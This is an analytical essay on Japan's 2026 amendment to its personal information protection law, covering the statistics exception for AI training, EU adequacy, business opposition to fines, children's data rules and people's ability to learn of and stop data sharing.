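In June, Koriyama's office asked for four changes to the bill. It wanted the Commission to report its rules on qualifying activities to the Diet before they took effect, and providers to have a legal duty to remove identifiers and share no more data than necessary. It also wanted people to receive individual notice and be able to refuse, and medical and other sensitive data to get extra protection, such as certification, audits and criminal penalties for breaches of confidentiality.

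The amendment that reached a vote, proposed by the Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito and Okinawa Whirlwind (a small group of lawmakers from Okinawa), was simpler and went further. It would have removed sensitive information from the exception altogether. The upper house committee rejected it on 8 July, according to Watanabe's newsletter on the bill's passage, *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の成立のご報告* (2026).

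The amendment would have fully met the critics' main objection, because hospitals would still have needed consent, or another exception, to share named histories. It would also have removed much of the exception's value for medicine. Two hospital groups could not have pooled diagnoses to train a model unless they processed the records so thoroughly that the law no longer treated them as personal data. Web scrapers would have stayed under the old rule on sensitive information. A duty to remove names would have allowed both uses and dealt with the worst consequences of a leak, but the amendment before the committee did not include that option.

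The parties that opposed the bill had different reasons. The Centrist Reform Alliance objected mainly to the sharing of medical data, but supported a companion bill on digital government. Sanseito, a nationalist party, opposed both bills because it feared that foreign companies would gain control of Japanese data. The Communist Party's newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, argued in a 25 June editorial that giving companies medical histories with names and addresses violates privacy as a basic human right. The newspaper also reported that Mikishi Daimon, a Communist member of the upper house committee, wanted the law to restrain AI that violates human rights rather than leave the matter to companies.

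*Akahata* reported that the Liberal Democratic Party, the Japan Innovation Party, the Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai voted for the bill in the upper house committee. In the lower house, these parties had supported wider use of data while asking for clear rules and effective enforcement. They also co-sponsored the first of the two supplementary resolutions with the Centrist Reform Alliance, which spoke against the bill.

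### What the two resolutions asked for

The lower house committee adopted its resolution on 21 May and the upper house committee on 8 July. Each has 14 points in much the same order, but the upper house version is more specific about sensitive data.

| Subject | Lower house committee | Upper house committee |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information under the exception | Make businesses keep it secure and supervise their contractors | Make it a priority for the Commission's supervision |
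| Medical histories | No separate request | Revise the medical guidelines to explain how sharing fits with doctors' confidentiality and research ethics |
| Other laws | No separate request | Respect special provisions in other laws and tell businesses about them |
| Public notices | The Commission should keep track of projects and publish what people need to know | The Commission should also monitor the notices, including those of foreign companies, and demand reports where appropriate |
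| Profiling | Keep studying whether to regulate it | The same |

Both committees also wanted measures to stop anyone from identifying a person by matching the data with other information. Watanabe reads the lower house's wording as a call to remove or disguise sensitive details before use. The wording is broad enough to support that reading, but neither committee expressly asked for names to be removed before a transfer, and Matsumoto had already rejected a general duty to remove them.

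The committees also asked the government to consult widely before making the rules, encourage privacy-enhancing technologies, put children's best interests first and make facial-data notices easy to see. They wanted firm action against list brokers that supply criminal lists, clear guidelines on fines, further study of group lawsuits, and more staff and money for the Commission.

Watanabe describes the upper house resolution as a list of homework for the Commission. In his view, lawmakers left to the resolution and the later rules a safeguard that they had declined to put into the Act. A patient can't enforce a supplementary resolution in court, and the government can respond to it slowly or in part. Even so, the October draft already calls for public notices that are transparent and easy to search, close to what both committees requested. For hospitals, the most important request is the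 one on doctors' confidentiality, since new medical guidelines could specify when sharing a named record is reasonable, which the health ministry's answer did not.

### The EU's adequacy finding

Weaker protection for sensitive data could also affect Japan's position with the European Union. In January 2019 the European Commission found that Japan protects personal data adequately, so European organisations can send it to Japanese businesses without special contracts. Japan's rules can differ from the EU's, but they must give "essentially equivalent" protection. The finding rests on the APPI and on supplementary rules that Japan's privacy regulator wrote for data from Europe. The European Commission must monitor Japan's protection and can suspend or withdraw the finding if it no longer meets that standard.

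Removing the consent requirement would not by itself put Japan below that standard. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows health data to be used for statistics without consent if a law permits it and provides suitable safeguards. Its concept of statistics also resembles the Japanese definition, since the result must be aggregate and nobody may use it to support a decision about a particular person.

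Under the GDPR, an organisation that can achieve its statistical purpose with data that doesn't identify people must use such data. The October draft is looser, because it lets organisations share names a project doesn't need if the data is not high-risk or if removing the names is technically difficult. The Japanese exception may also cover training a commercial general-purpose model. European regulators have mostly judged such training under the "legitimate interests" test, and passing that test does not on its own permit the use of health data.

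Ochiai argues that the amendment as a whole, with its administrative fines and its protections for children and biometric data, brings the intensity of Japan's supervision closer to that of the GDPR. A European review would have to weigh these gains against the exception, so the claim that the amendment puts the finding in immediate danger goes too far. The risk depends a good deal on the rules about names. The upper house committee seems to have seen the connection, because it asked the government to consider consistency with the GDPR when interpreting the concept of making statistics.

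As of early December 2026, no EU institution appears to have responded publicly to the amendment. The exception isn't yet in force and its detailed rules are still in draft, so the European Commission has little finished law to assess. If the Commission withdrew the finding, European companies could still send data to Japan, but they would generally need approved contracts or another legal safeguard for each arrangement. Japanese businesses that handle European data, including some of the AI developers the government wants to help, would bear much of that cost.

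## The business case: penalties should not deter lawful data use

Japanese companies had asked for years to share data without consent, and their federations welcomed the statistics exception but opposed the penalties that came with it. In April 2024, two months before the Commission's interim report, eight business bodies strongly opposed both fines and group lawsuits in 経団連ほか's *個人情報保護法の3年ごと見直しに対する意見* (2024). They thought both could discourage companies, including small ones, from using personal data. The signatories included Keidanren (経団連), the main business federation, the Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry, the Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟, "the Association") and groups for fintech, the sharing economy and privacy technology.

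### Why careful companies might drop lawful projects

The business case starts from uncertainty about what the law forbids. Suppose a shop wants to count returning customers with cameras, but its lawyers can't tell whether the software produces facial-feature data. If it does, customers can demand that the shop stop using their data, and the count may become useless. Keidanren's digital economy committee said in April 2025 that a vague definition can lead a company to spend so long classifying its data that it misses the opportunity, or to assume the worst and give the project up. A possible fine makes giving up more attractive. People who trade in stolen lists don't seek legal advice first, so a badly drawn penalty could reduce lawful uses more than unlawful ones.

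Honest companies also do most of the compliance work. The eight bodies complained that a company had to report a suspected cyberattack within about three to five days, even if it put only one person's data at risk. The company had to report even when the evidence suggested that no outsider had seen the data, unless it was completely certain. A company that never looks for leaks avoids this work. In its July 2024 comments on the interim report, the Association added that businesses struggle to sort their data into the Act's overlapping categories, and named six of them. The amendment creates two more, for facial-feature data and for contact details.

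The eight federations doubted that Japan needed new penalties. They said that businesses obeyed the Act, and pointed out that the Commission had hardly ever issued an order. Information law scholar Katsuya Uga told BUSINESS LAWYERS that orders were rare because the old legal test was so strict that the Commission could seldom meet it. The Commission issued only one emergency order in 20 years. The small number of orders is therefore weak evidence of how many companies break the law.

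The Association also questioned whether fines suit privacy law. Other Japanese laws use fines to take away illegal profits, and the Association could not see which privacy violations produce such profits. Shuya Hayashi, a law professor at Nagoya University, rejected the idea that administrative fines belong only in economic law. The obvious example of a profitable privacy violation is a list broker selling names to fraudsters. By April 2025 the Association, though still strongly opposed to fines, was asking whether the law could limit them to such cases.

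The federations gave examples of lawful and useful projects that companies could not pursue because of the consent rules. The eight bodies reported that drug companies could hardly use the public health exception, because it excluded product development and patents. Businesses that wanted to share data about payment fraud needed consent from the people they suspected. The amendment loosens several of these rules. Nobody could point to a Japanese company that had dropped a lawful project for fear of a privacy fine, because the Act had no such fines.

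One expert or organisation, unnamed in the government's April 2025 summary of opinions, cited the United States as a counterexample to the concern that penalties deter data use. American regulators impose civil penalties for privacy violations, and American companies still lead the world in using data. This shows that penalties and heavy data use can coexist, but not how much more data those companies would use without the penalties.

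Fear of fines makes most sense where a fine can reach a percentage of a company's turnover, as in Europe, because one mistake could then cost far more than the project would ever earn. The fine in Japan's final version takes only the gain from the violation and does not apply to a company that took due care. That removes much of the risk for the shop with the cameras, although it would still have to pay legal fees.

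### How the proposal changed between 2024 and 2026

The idea of a fine survived two years of opposition in a narrower form, while group lawsuits disappeared.

| Stage | Administrative fines | Group lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, June 2024 | Under study, for illegal profits and for payments avoided by ignoring a suspected leak | Under study, both to stop violations and to recover losses |
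| Expert panel, December 2024 | A possible scheme for four types of violation, with arguments for and against | Possible designs, with arguments for and against |
| Commission's policy paper, March 2025 | Left for further discussion | Left for further discussion |
| Policy direction, January 2026 | Included | Dropped |
| Bill, April 2026 | Included for serious cases, but not for leaks caused by poor security | Absent |

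Few of the public comments on the interim report addressed fines or remedies for individuals. Of the 2,448 comments the Commission received, 1,486 concerned generative AI, 52 dealt with fines and 48 with remedies, according to its January 2025 account of the review. The Association opposed both proposals in its comments and said the examples of finable conduct were too vague for a company to predict what would lead to a fine.

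The Commission left both questions to the expert panel, which met seven times between July and December 2024. While the panel was still meeting, the Association (新経済連盟) asked the government not to rush into legislation and to establish first that a new law was necessary (*「個人情報保護法のいわゆる3年ごと見直しの検討の充実に向けた視点」について*, 2024).

After the panel reported, the Association complained that the panel's scheme for fines was extremely broad and had no limits. This was an exaggeration, since the summary of opinions shows that the scheme already had limits based on the company's fault, the harm to people's rights and the scale of the violation. One supporter accepted the limits on harm and scale only to get the system started, and wanted the next review to remove them. The Association had a better point when it said that the panel's members had never agreed on what counted as a "malicious" case. Another opponent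 objected that the report gave arguments on both sides but still did not explain why Japan needed the fines.

The Commission postponed its decision in March 2025. In April, its secretariat repeated in slides for a government meeting that the need for both systems required more discussion. That month, Keidanren commented at length on consent, children and facial data, but said only that enforcement needed separate, careful debate.

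Supporters of the penalties argued that they should accompany the looser rules that business wanted. One contributor to the summary said industry had long awaited the proposal to make AI development easier, and argued that it was "inseparable" from fines and group lawsuits. On this argument, if the law stops checking data uses in advance, it must punish misuse and compensate victims afterwards, or consumers will lose trust and companies will find data harder to obtain. Another contributor described a business that paid a criminal fine of 3 million yen under a consumer law but kept billions of yen in illegal profits.

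The January 2026 policy direction included fines but dropped group lawsuits. The lawyers 河合 and 石川 (2026), in *個人情報保護法 いわゆる3年ごと見直しの制度改正方針の公表*, saw the fines as part of an effort to keep Japan in line with regulation abroad. Uga attributed the loss of group lawsuits to business opposition and agreed that this opposition had also helped to narrow the fines. 新保 (2025), in *個人情報保護法の制度的課題と令和7年改正に向けた考察*, had already described the review as taking many twists and turns, and gave business opposition to fines as his example.

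Fines may have survived because the government could narrow them with conditions and leave the decision to the Commission, which companies already deal with, whereas group lawsuits would have let outside organisations choose the targets. But the narrowing did not help every company. In June 2024 the Commission considered fines for businesses that saved money by ignoring a suspected leak, but under the final law, as Uga pointed out, a company can neglect security, undercut its competitors on price and keep the savings after its data leaks. Companies that paid for proper security have reason to resent this, which weakens the claim that stronger penalties mainly burden honest companies.

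### Group lawsuits and the fear of abuse

The consumer organisations that would have brought group lawsuits can already sue over misleading advertising, unfair contract terms and some kinds of financial loss. They can also claim compensation for distress, but only if people lost money as well or the business acted deliberately. If a clinic carelessly leaks 20,000 diagnoses and nobody loses money, no organisation can claim for the patients. Each patient could sue alone, but few would, because they would have to prove the case to win a small sum.

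The Association wanted to see how recent changes to the collective-redress law worked before the Diet extended it. It also argued that privacy violations are harder to recognise from outside than misleading advertisements. Only someone with access to a company's systems can tell how it used a customer list. If a woman started receiving scam calls a week after giving her number to a furniture shop, a consumer organisation might threaten to sue the shop, which would then have to investigate and show that the number leaked from somewhere else. The Association feared many such demands against companies that had done nothing wrong.

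Business groups had made similar predictions before. In 2011 Keidanren's consumer-law group pointed to American class actions and called for strict safeguards against abuse. In November 2013 the Association warned upper house members that the collective-redress bill could seriously damage sound businesses. It objected mainly that an organisation could sue before any consumer had authorised the suit, which would make suits too easy to bring.

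The Diet passed the bill, and according to Uga's figures, consumer organisations bring about five suits a year to stop violations and about one a year for collective redress. The usual complaint today is that they use the system too little. Uga noted that opponents of Japan's freedom of information law also predicted abusive litigation, but the law has produced fewer than 20 suits a year on average. Uga added that businesses feared a wave of suits when a 2015 amendment to the APPI gave people an enforceable right to make requests about their own data, but no such wave came.

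These figures are strong evidence against a flood of lawsuits but weaker evidence about threatening letters, because court statistics don't count disputes that end before a suit. Privacy cases might outnumber consumer cases, since leaks are common, but the same few organisations would need the money and lawyers to bring them.

Uga also argued that private suits would make up for the Commission's limited staff of about 240. His own figures make this doubtful, because organisations that bring one redress suit a year would not relieve the Commission of much work. The suits would be most useful in cases like the clinic's, where patients need compensation that a fine would not give them. The fear of abuse was therefore a poor reason to drop group lawsuits, although they would probably have added less enforcement than their supporters hoped.

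### What business gained and what it asked of the rules

Businesses gained the statistics exception, easier sharing where a contract requires it, fewer notices after minor leaks and a narrow fine, and they avoided group lawsuits. They had to accept the existence of fines, a direct duty on contractors and new rules for children. They also had to accept rules on facial data and cookie identifiers, which the Association had opposed outright.

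Neither Keidanren nor the Association appears to have published a new list of requests since the Cabinet approved the bill. Their most detailed requests date from April 2025, and the Act has since settled some of them, mostly against business. Keidanren wanted recipients to be able to pass shared data on under the same conditions, and wanted companies to be able to describe recipients in general terms instead of naming each one, but the Act allows neither.

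Several other requests still matter for the rules and guidelines:

- Both bodies wanted clear examples of AI development that counts as making statistics.
- The Association wanted a provider's acceptance of the recipient's standard terms to count as a written agreement.
- It also wanted developers to be able to train on shared data even if traces of personal information remain in the model, as long as they take steps to stop the model from revealing them.
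- Keidanren wanted simpler public notices for trial projects that companies need to keep confidential.
- It also wanted a precise definition of facial-feature data, with examples.

Confidential trials will be hard to accommodate because patients receive no individual notice and both Diet committees wanted the Commission to keep track of projects. The Association also reported a worry that announcing a project in advance could bring hostile press coverage even when the risk to people was small. But companies with risky projects would also want to avoid that coverage, so the worry doesn't justify weaker notices.

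The Association's most persuasive request concerned what buyers may do with a finished model. It gave the example of several companies that pool records of normal and fraudulent transactions, train a fraud-detection model and share it with competitors. This model scores individual customers, so it raises the same legal question as the general hiring model. Excluding every model that later scores people would block a useful defence against fraud, but ignoring later use would also permit the hiring model. The Commission could separate the two with a rule based on what the score decides, such as whether a person gets a job or whether a bank double-checks a payment.

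Keidanren also asked for enough time between the final rules and the date the law takes effect, since companies can't redesign their systems until they know what the rules require. The main part of the law must take effect by 16 July 2028, so any delay in finishing the rules will leave companies less time to prepare.

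## What the rules for children under 16 protect

The amendment puts a parental consent requirement for using children's data into the Act for the first time and sets one age, under 16. According to PwC Legal Japan, the Act previously had no provisions specifically about children, and the Commission's guidelines and published answers gave only limited help. Under that guidance, businesses were generally expected to get consent from a parent or other legal representative for children up to about 12 to 15, so a company that stopped asking parents at 13 and one that asked until 15 could both say they were following it. Summaries of the amendment often report that companies will "still" need a parent's consent, which is misleading because the earlier requirement appeared only in guidance.

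A company does not need a parent's consent for everything it does with a child's data, although the summaries also suggest that it does. The Act requires consent only at certain points, and the amendment adds no new ones for children. For example, a maths app that has announced that it analyses users' answers to improve its exercises can do so without asking any parent, both now and after the amendment takes effect.

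Before the amendment, 藤村 and 板倉 (2024) wanted legislation to settle how schools and companies should obtain consent for children's data, and favoured a test based on whether a child can judge the consequences of consenting. Such a test would suit individual children better than a fixed age limit, since some 13-year-olds understand data sharing better than their parents. But an online service with a million users can't assess each child's judgement, so an age limit is easier to apply.

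### Consent and notices go to the parent

For children under 16, Article 40-2 replaces "the person" with "the person's legal representative" wherever the Act gives someone a say over their data. Watanabe explains that, in principle, this covers consent, notices, requests to see data and requests to stop its use. For example, if a game company leaks a 12-year-old's chat messages, it must notify a parent. Under the Commission's January 2026 policy direction, public bodies, including public schools, will have similar rules.

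The rule is harder to apply when a company doesn't know a user's age. In their article-by-article notes on the bill, Watanabe and colleagues say a major open question is how the rule applies to companies with a good reason for not knowing. A site that sells office furniture has little reason to expect 14-year-old customers, but a site full of cartoon games should expect users that age.

Companies may be able to rely on consent they already hold. Transitional provisions treat a parent's earlier consent as valid if it meets the new standard, and in some cases they treat a child's own earlier consent as the parent's. The notes include no criteria for when a child's consent would qualify. A generous interpretation would let companies collect consent from 15-year-olds until the law takes effect and rely on it afterwards. Parents could then exercise the new right to stop the data use, but only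 if they knew about it.

### Parents can stop a use without proving a violation

Normally, a person who wants a company to stop using their data must give a reason listed in the Act, such as that the company broke certain rules or no longer needs the data. Article 35(9) removes this condition for children under 16, so a parent can ask a company to stop using the child's data, delete it or stop giving it to others, even if the company has done nothing wrong. Article 35(10) covers the company's duty to comply. Watanabe stresses that this lets a family end a service's use of the child's data later, whether or not a parent originally agreed to it.

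The Act allows companies to refuse in some cases, including where stopping would seriously interfere with the proper running of the business. A game company could probably keep the payment records it needs for its accounts, but would have difficulty justifying keeping a child's playing history for recommendations. The right also covers only "retained personal data", meaning data the company has the authority to correct, delete or stop sharing. A data-entry firm working for a school would normally lack that authority, so the parent would have to ask the school.

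PwC Legal Japan describes this as the child's right, but according to Watanabe's account of Article 40-2, the parent makes the request. A 15-year-old who regrets joining a social network may therefore need a parent's help to use the easier procedure. At 16 she can act for herself, but the special right no longer covers her, so she would apparently have to give one of the ordinary reasons. By contrast, the GDPR's right to erasure covers data that an online service collected from a child on the basis of consent, and according to its recitals, the person can still use the right after growing up. Young people often regret what they shared at 13 only when they apply for a job or university, so the Japanese right may end just before many of them would want it.

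### The child's best interests

Article 58-3 requires companies to give priority to the child's best interests when they handle the child's data. According to PwC Legal Japan, it places the same duty on legal representatives. Watanabe thinks it could guide how the Commission interprets the Act in cases of:

- screens designed to trick children into agreeing
- features that encourage dependence or very long use
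- pressure to spend too much
- biased recommendation systems.

Even with a parent's valid consent, a video app might fail to put a child's interests first if it used the child's viewing history to keep her watching past midnight.

The sources disagree about whom the duty protects. The policy direction proposed it for "minors", who in Japan are people under 18, and PwC Legal Japan also uses that word. Watanabe describes it as a duty towards people under 16. If the duty covers all minors, it protects 16- and 17-year-olds too, but they give their own consent and have no special right to stop a use of their data.

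The duty in Article 58-3 is broad but difficult to enforce. A company must consider the child's interests, but the Act does not specify what it must then do, and a breach alone cannot lead to an administrative fine. The duty's value will depend on whether the Commission includes specific examples in its guidelines. An instruction such as "Do not use children's late-night activity to time notifications" would be easier for companies to follow and inspectors to check than a general instruction to consider children's interests.

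### Why the government chose 16

According to Watanabe, the government gave three reasons for setting the age limit at 16. Japanese civil courts do not put witnesses under 16 on oath, foreign laws use similar ages, and the government wanted a clearer line than the existing guidance, which covered children up to about 12 to 15.

The comparison with witnesses is reasonable but limited. A child who doesn't understand an oath may not understand a promise about data, but the rule also covers a 15-year-old who understands both. The need for clarity supports a fixed age but not 16 in particular, because 13 would be just as clear. An advantage of 16 is that it covers everyone the guidance might have covered. But pupils turn 16 at different times during the first year of high school, so a class using one app would include some who can consent for themselves and some who can't.

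The GDPR also sets the age at 16, but it lets each member state lower it to as little as 13. Its age rule applies when an online service offered directly to a child relies on consent. Japan's rule also covers offline businesses, such as a swimming school that wants to pass its membership list to a sports shop.

### Whether AI training needs a parent's consent

Neither the government nor the Commission appears to have said whether an organisation needs a parent's consent to share a child's data under the statistics exception. The wording of the two rules suggests that it does not need consent.

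Under Article 40-2, a parent gives any consent the Act requires from a child under 16. The exception removes the consent requirement, so the parent's consent is not needed. Parents may not be notified either, because the provider and recipient only have to publish their plans.

Article 40-2 affects the amendment's exception for uses that clearly don't go against the person's wishes. Watanabe and colleagues say that, for a child under 16, the organisation must look at its contract or other dealings with the legal representative instead of the child. The parent matters there because the exception depends on someone's wishes. Replacing the child with a parent makes no difference to the statistics exception, which doesn't depend on anyone's wishes.

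The official statements are consistent with this interpretation. The January policy direction proposed both the waiver of consent and the new rule on legal representatives, and did not exclude children from the waiver. Watanabe also reports that the government told the Diet it would not limit in advance which personal data could be given to recipients. That exchange was mainly about medical histories, so it does not settle the question for children, but it makes an unstated exclusion of children unlikely.

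Japan's special law on medical data lets patients refuse to have their records shared, and the 2026 amendment adds similar provisions on legal representatives to that law. A parent who receives a notice from a hospital under the special law can therefore keep a child's records out. But if the same hospital shares the records under the statistics exception, it doesn't have to notify the parent or offer a way to refuse.

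The best argument for involving parents comes from the best-interests duty. A hospital could hardly claim to put children first if it sent an AI developer their psychiatric treatment records with names attached when coded records would have worked. But it could meet the duty by removing the names, without asking any parent. A provider could also argue that children benefit from the finished model, for example if it detects a rare childhood disease earlier.

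The Commission could still give parents a role through its rules on which activities count as low-risk, for instance by requiring projects that use children's sensitive information to let parents refuse. In late August 2026 it prepared an overview of the matters that orders and rules must settle, but as of early December it does not appear to have published draft rules on children.

### Whether a parent can withdraw data from AI training

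The right to stop a use probably applies to data shared under the exception, because the right doesn't depend on consent. Watanabe's account of the exception mentions no waiver of stop-use requests. If a school or an app holds a child's records as retained personal data, a parent should be able to tell it not to give those records to an AI developer. The organisation could refuse only on grounds in the Act, and omitting one child's records from a million would seldom seriously disrupt a project.

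After the transfer, stopping the app's own use would not remove the developer's copy. The parent could make a separate request to the developer if the developer holds the child's record as retained personal data and can find it. Replacing names with codes before the transfer protects the child if the file leaks, but it makes withdrawal harder because the developer may be unable to tell which record belongs to which child.

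Once training ends, a request to delete a child's data will probably achieve little. A model that qualifies under the exception must not contain information about an individual, so it legally contains no personal data to delete. The developer might also argue that retraining the model without one child's record would seriously disrupt its business. Parents therefore need to act before training starts, although the Act does not entitle them to individual notice beforehand.

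### A learning app with 15-year-old users

Suppose a learning app has 200,000 users aged 15. It holds their names, test answers and study times, and for some, a note about a reading disorder. A chain of private tutoring schools wants to use the records to advertise to pupils who are falling behind. An AI developer wants to use the same records to train a general model that recognises common mistakes in algebra.

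The advertising needs consent because the app would be giving personal data to another company. Under Article 40-2, each pupil's legal representative must give that consent, so a box ticked by the pupil after the law takes effect would not be enough. The app can't use the statistics exception, which excludes personal advertising. Sending an advertising code instead of each name wouldn't avoid the rule either, because the app can easily match the code to the pupil's account. If a free website has no accounts and doesn't know who its visitors are, it needs consent only when it expects the recipient to link their browsing history to identifiable people.

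For the AI project, the app would share only what the developer needs. An algebra model doesn't need pupils' names and probably doesn't need the notes about reading disorders. If the project met all the exception's conditions, the app wouldn't need any parent's consent. The developer could not also use the records to predict each pupil's exam results.

| | Advertising | AI training under the exception |
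|---|---|---|
| Parent's consent | Required | Apparently not required |
| How a parent learns of the plan | From the request for consent | From a public notice, if the parent finds it |
| Stopping it before the data leaves the app | Refuse consent or make a stop-use request | Make a stop-use request |
| Stopping it afterwards | Ask the app and the tutoring chain | Ask the developer before it trains the model |
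| After the pupil turns 16 | The pupil decides about new sharing | Apparently still no consent required |

Parents have more control over the advertising, even though both companies may receive records about the same pupils. The tutoring chain would use a pupil's weaknesses to sell her something, whereas the finished algebra model would not reveal anything about her. This is a weaker reason for treating the companies differently while the developer still holds the records, particularly if they include the notes about reading disorders. Letting parents refuse in advance would protect families who object and probably wouldn't hinder the project much, because the app already has its users' contact details and a general model doesn't need every pupil's records.

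### Age checks that collect more data

To apply these rules, a company has to know which users are under 16. Watanabe points out that a service will struggle to comply with Article 40-2 if it never asks about age, but will collect far more data than it needs if it asks everyone for an identity document. A leak could then expose the documents of both children and adults.

The government told the Diet that it could not set one standard for checking age, because the right method would depend on the service, the data and the circumstances. It said guidelines would list the factors to consider and give examples. This is sensible because the risks vary widely. A learning app sold to schools already has each pupil's year group and rarely needs another check. A recipe site could ask for a year of birth, or avoid sharing personal data. A social network that shares children's locations should do more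 than ask, since many children will enter a false birthday.

Checking that a parent gave consent is a separate problem from checking the child's age. A 14-year-old can enter a second email address of her own as her parent's and approve the request herself. A company could ask for a parent's payment card or identity document, but this again raises the problem of collecting too much data and may exclude families without a card. The guidelines will need to explain how certain a company must be of both the child's age and the parent's identity.

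The statistics exception could also discourage companies from checking users' ages. A company that wants to sell data for advertising must find out which users need a parent's consent, but one that shares data only for AI training has less reason to check, because it doesn't need consent from users of any age. It must still respect children's best interests and parents' requests to stop using their children's data, but it can easily overlook both duties if it doesn't know which users are children.

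### Parents who do not act in the child's interests

The rules rely on parents to protect their children. According to Watanabe, lawmakers from the Centrist Reform Alliance and the Democratic Party for the People, among others, objected in the Diet that a parent who abuses a child could still consent for that child. The government replied that a parent can't consent after a court has removed or suspended their parental authority. Until then, the law lets a legal representative decide for the child.

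This gives companies a clear rule, which they need because they can't investigate families. But court proceedings take time, and many abused children never have a case in court. Requests for a child's data can also be dangerous. If a mother has fled with her daughter, the father may still be the girl's legal representative and could ask an app company for her location history. Article 33 already lets a company refuse to disclose data when this could harm the person or someone else, but the company has to realise the danger exists. A breach notice could also endanger a girl who has written to a counselling service about violence at home, if the service leaked her messages and then notified the violent parent.

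Katsuya Uga told BUSINESS LAWYERS that the Act should have included rules for conflicts of interest between children and their representatives. He wants the Commission to specify what the best-interests duty requires, through rules or guidelines. He also thinks the national government should learn from some local governments' former privacy ordinances, which required both the child and the representative to consent when their interests conflicted.

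His proposal would work best where staff know the family, as in a school or a child welfare office. An online service usually can't detect the conflict that would trigger the second consent. The Commission could instead recommend getting consent from both the parent and any child above a certain age, perhaps 12. This would let a 14-year-old stop a parent from selling her data, though it wouldn't protect a small child or a teenager whose parent forces her to agree. Counselling services would need a different rule that lets them withhold notices from a parent who may be dangerous.

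The new "reasonable grounds" for not seeking a parent's consent are useful when an abusive parent would refuse it. A school that suspects abuse could tell a child welfare office about a pupil's injuries without first asking the father who may have caused them, even if it could reach him by telephone.

### Profiling of pupils

Lawmakers also warned that companies could combine parents' incomes with children's grades and use the results to discriminate. A private school might give priority to applicants from rich families whose marks are likely to improve, or a tutoring company might offer its best teachers only to pupils whose parents can pay for years of lessons. The government pointed in reply to the existing ban on improper use.

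That answer covered only unlawful discrimination, and treating pupils differently according to their parents' income is not always unlawful. The ban also covers uses that encourage "unjust" acts, so the Commission could apply it to some lawful but unfair practices. The Commission would have to say which ones, because companies can't easily predict what an inspector will consider unjust.

The consent rule offers only partial protection. A tutoring company that wants to buy grades from a learning app needs the parents' consent, and the statistics exception doesn't cover scores for individual pupils. But if the company already holds both the grades and the family's payment history, it can generally combine them for a purpose it has announced. A parent could use the new right to stop this, but only if they found out about it. The best-interests duty applies even when no parent objects, so it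 is the most promising basis for limits on profiling. For example, the Commission could say in its guidelines that a company does not put a child first if it uses the family's income to decide how much teaching the child receives.

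## Whether people can find out about the use of their data and stop it

Under the statistics exception, organisations publish a notice instead of asking each person for consent. Anyone who objects has to find that notice, and then needs a legal ground to make the organisation stop.

### What the notice must contain

A business that collects sensitive information from public web pages must first publish its name and a description of the statistics or model it plans to make. When a provider shares personal data, the provider and the recipient must each publish both names and the plan. Commission rules can require further details. Watanabe expects a notice to give the source of the data, the kinds of information involved, any transfer to others and a contact point.

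The Act doesn't settle how specific the description must be. Uehara, in a lawyer's newsletter on the bill, *個人情報保護法の改正と企業実務に与える影響（上）* (2026), asks whether "AI development" would be enough or a developer must also describe what its model will do. Uehara thinks the Commission may well demand detail, because the Act forbids any use beyond what the published project requires. If "AI development" were enough, a developer could later choose almost any training without breaking that ban.

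A business that scrapes data, or receives it from a provider, must keep its notice up for as long as it handles the data. It generally has to announce substantive changes in advance, but can report a new company name promptly afterwards. The provider's duty seems lighter. Article 30-2(6), which makes the duty continuous for shared data, applies to the recipient, and the October draft cites only the previous paragraph for the provider. A hospital might therefore be able to remove its notice once it has sent the records, leaving the only notice on the website of a company its patients may never have heard of. The recipient's duty also appears to end when it deletes the data, so a patient who looks later may find no notice.

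The draft calls for notices that are transparent and easy to search. According to Rijo, each data-sharing arrangement would have one public web page that names both parties and that search engines can read, though this is still only a proposal. Such a page would stop companies from hiding a notice behind a login or in a scanned image.

### One patient's chances of learning about a transfer

Suppose a hospital in Sendai shares 300,000 records with an AI developer, including that of a woman it treated for epilepsy. Both organisations publish a notice that meets the draft standard, but nobody writes to her. She could find the notice by searching online for the hospital's name and "AI", but she has no reason to. The notice doesn't list patients, so searching for her own name wouldn't help. She will probably never know her record was shared unless a newspaper, a patients' group or the hospital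 tells her.

If she does find the notice, she still has to work out whether the project includes her record. She could tell from a description such as "neurology patients treated since 2015", but if the description were only "medical records held by the hospital", she would have to write to one of the organisations and ask.

People whose public posts a developer has scraped are in a worse position than the patient, who at least knows which hospital has her records. A man who once described his alcoholism on a forum would have to check the notices of every AI company that might have copied the page, including foreign ones.

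A central list would help both of them. Watanabe reads the upper house committee's resolution as meaning that a notice on a company's own website is not enough and that the Commission will have to compile the notices. The government also told the Diet that it would look at the number of published notices when it reviews the amendment. The Commission would have to collect the notices to count them, so publishing a list would take little extra effort. A list searchable by provider would let the patient check her hospital quickly, and journalists and patients' groups could monitor it on behalf of people who never check. But the Act doesn't require such a list, and the resolution is not binding.

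### The ordinary right to stop a use

Finding the notice gives the patient no right to refuse. Under Article 35, a person who makes a stop-use request normally has to show that the organisation:

- used the information improperly or beyond its stated purpose, or obtained it unlawfully
- gave it to a third party unlawfully
- no longer needs it, has had a reportable leak of it, or is otherwise likely to harm the person's rights or legitimate interests.

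In the October draft, these requests apply to both sides of a transfer. The patient could ask the hospital to stop sharing her data and the developer to stop using it or erase it. But if both have met the exception's conditions, the transfer is lawful, and the developer needs the records until it has trained the model. She would then have to argue that the project is likely to harm her legitimate interests, and disliking it would probably not be enough.

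She would have a stronger case if the hospital had broken a condition of the exception. Watanabe explains that a transfer without the required notice or written agreement can fall outside the exception and become an ordinary breach of the consent rule. The same applies if the hospital sent names that the developer plainly didn't need. But a patient can't see which data fields a hospital sent. If there was no notice, she would have grounds to object but would be even less likely to know about the transfer.

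The Japan Federation of Bar Associations wants people to be able to withdraw their data before it becomes statistics, even if no one has broken the law. As with children's records, a request made after training would probably achieve little.

The government does not appear to have answered this demand directly. The low-risk argument in the Commission's February 2025 policy paper is a reason not to let people withdraw from a finished result, but it does not cover the period before the result is finished, which is the federation's concern.

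A better argument against the federation's proposal is that withdrawals could distort the results. If people with schizophrenia withdrew more often than other patients, a model trained on the remaining records might be worse at recognising schizophrenia, which would harm others with the illness. But Japan's special law on medical data already lets patients refuse, so the government has accepted this risk elsewhere. It could also measure how many patients withdraw before deciding the problem is serious.

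### Facial-feature data

The amendment lets people stop the use of their facial-feature data even when that use is lawful. Children under 16 have a similar right, which a legal representative exercises for them.

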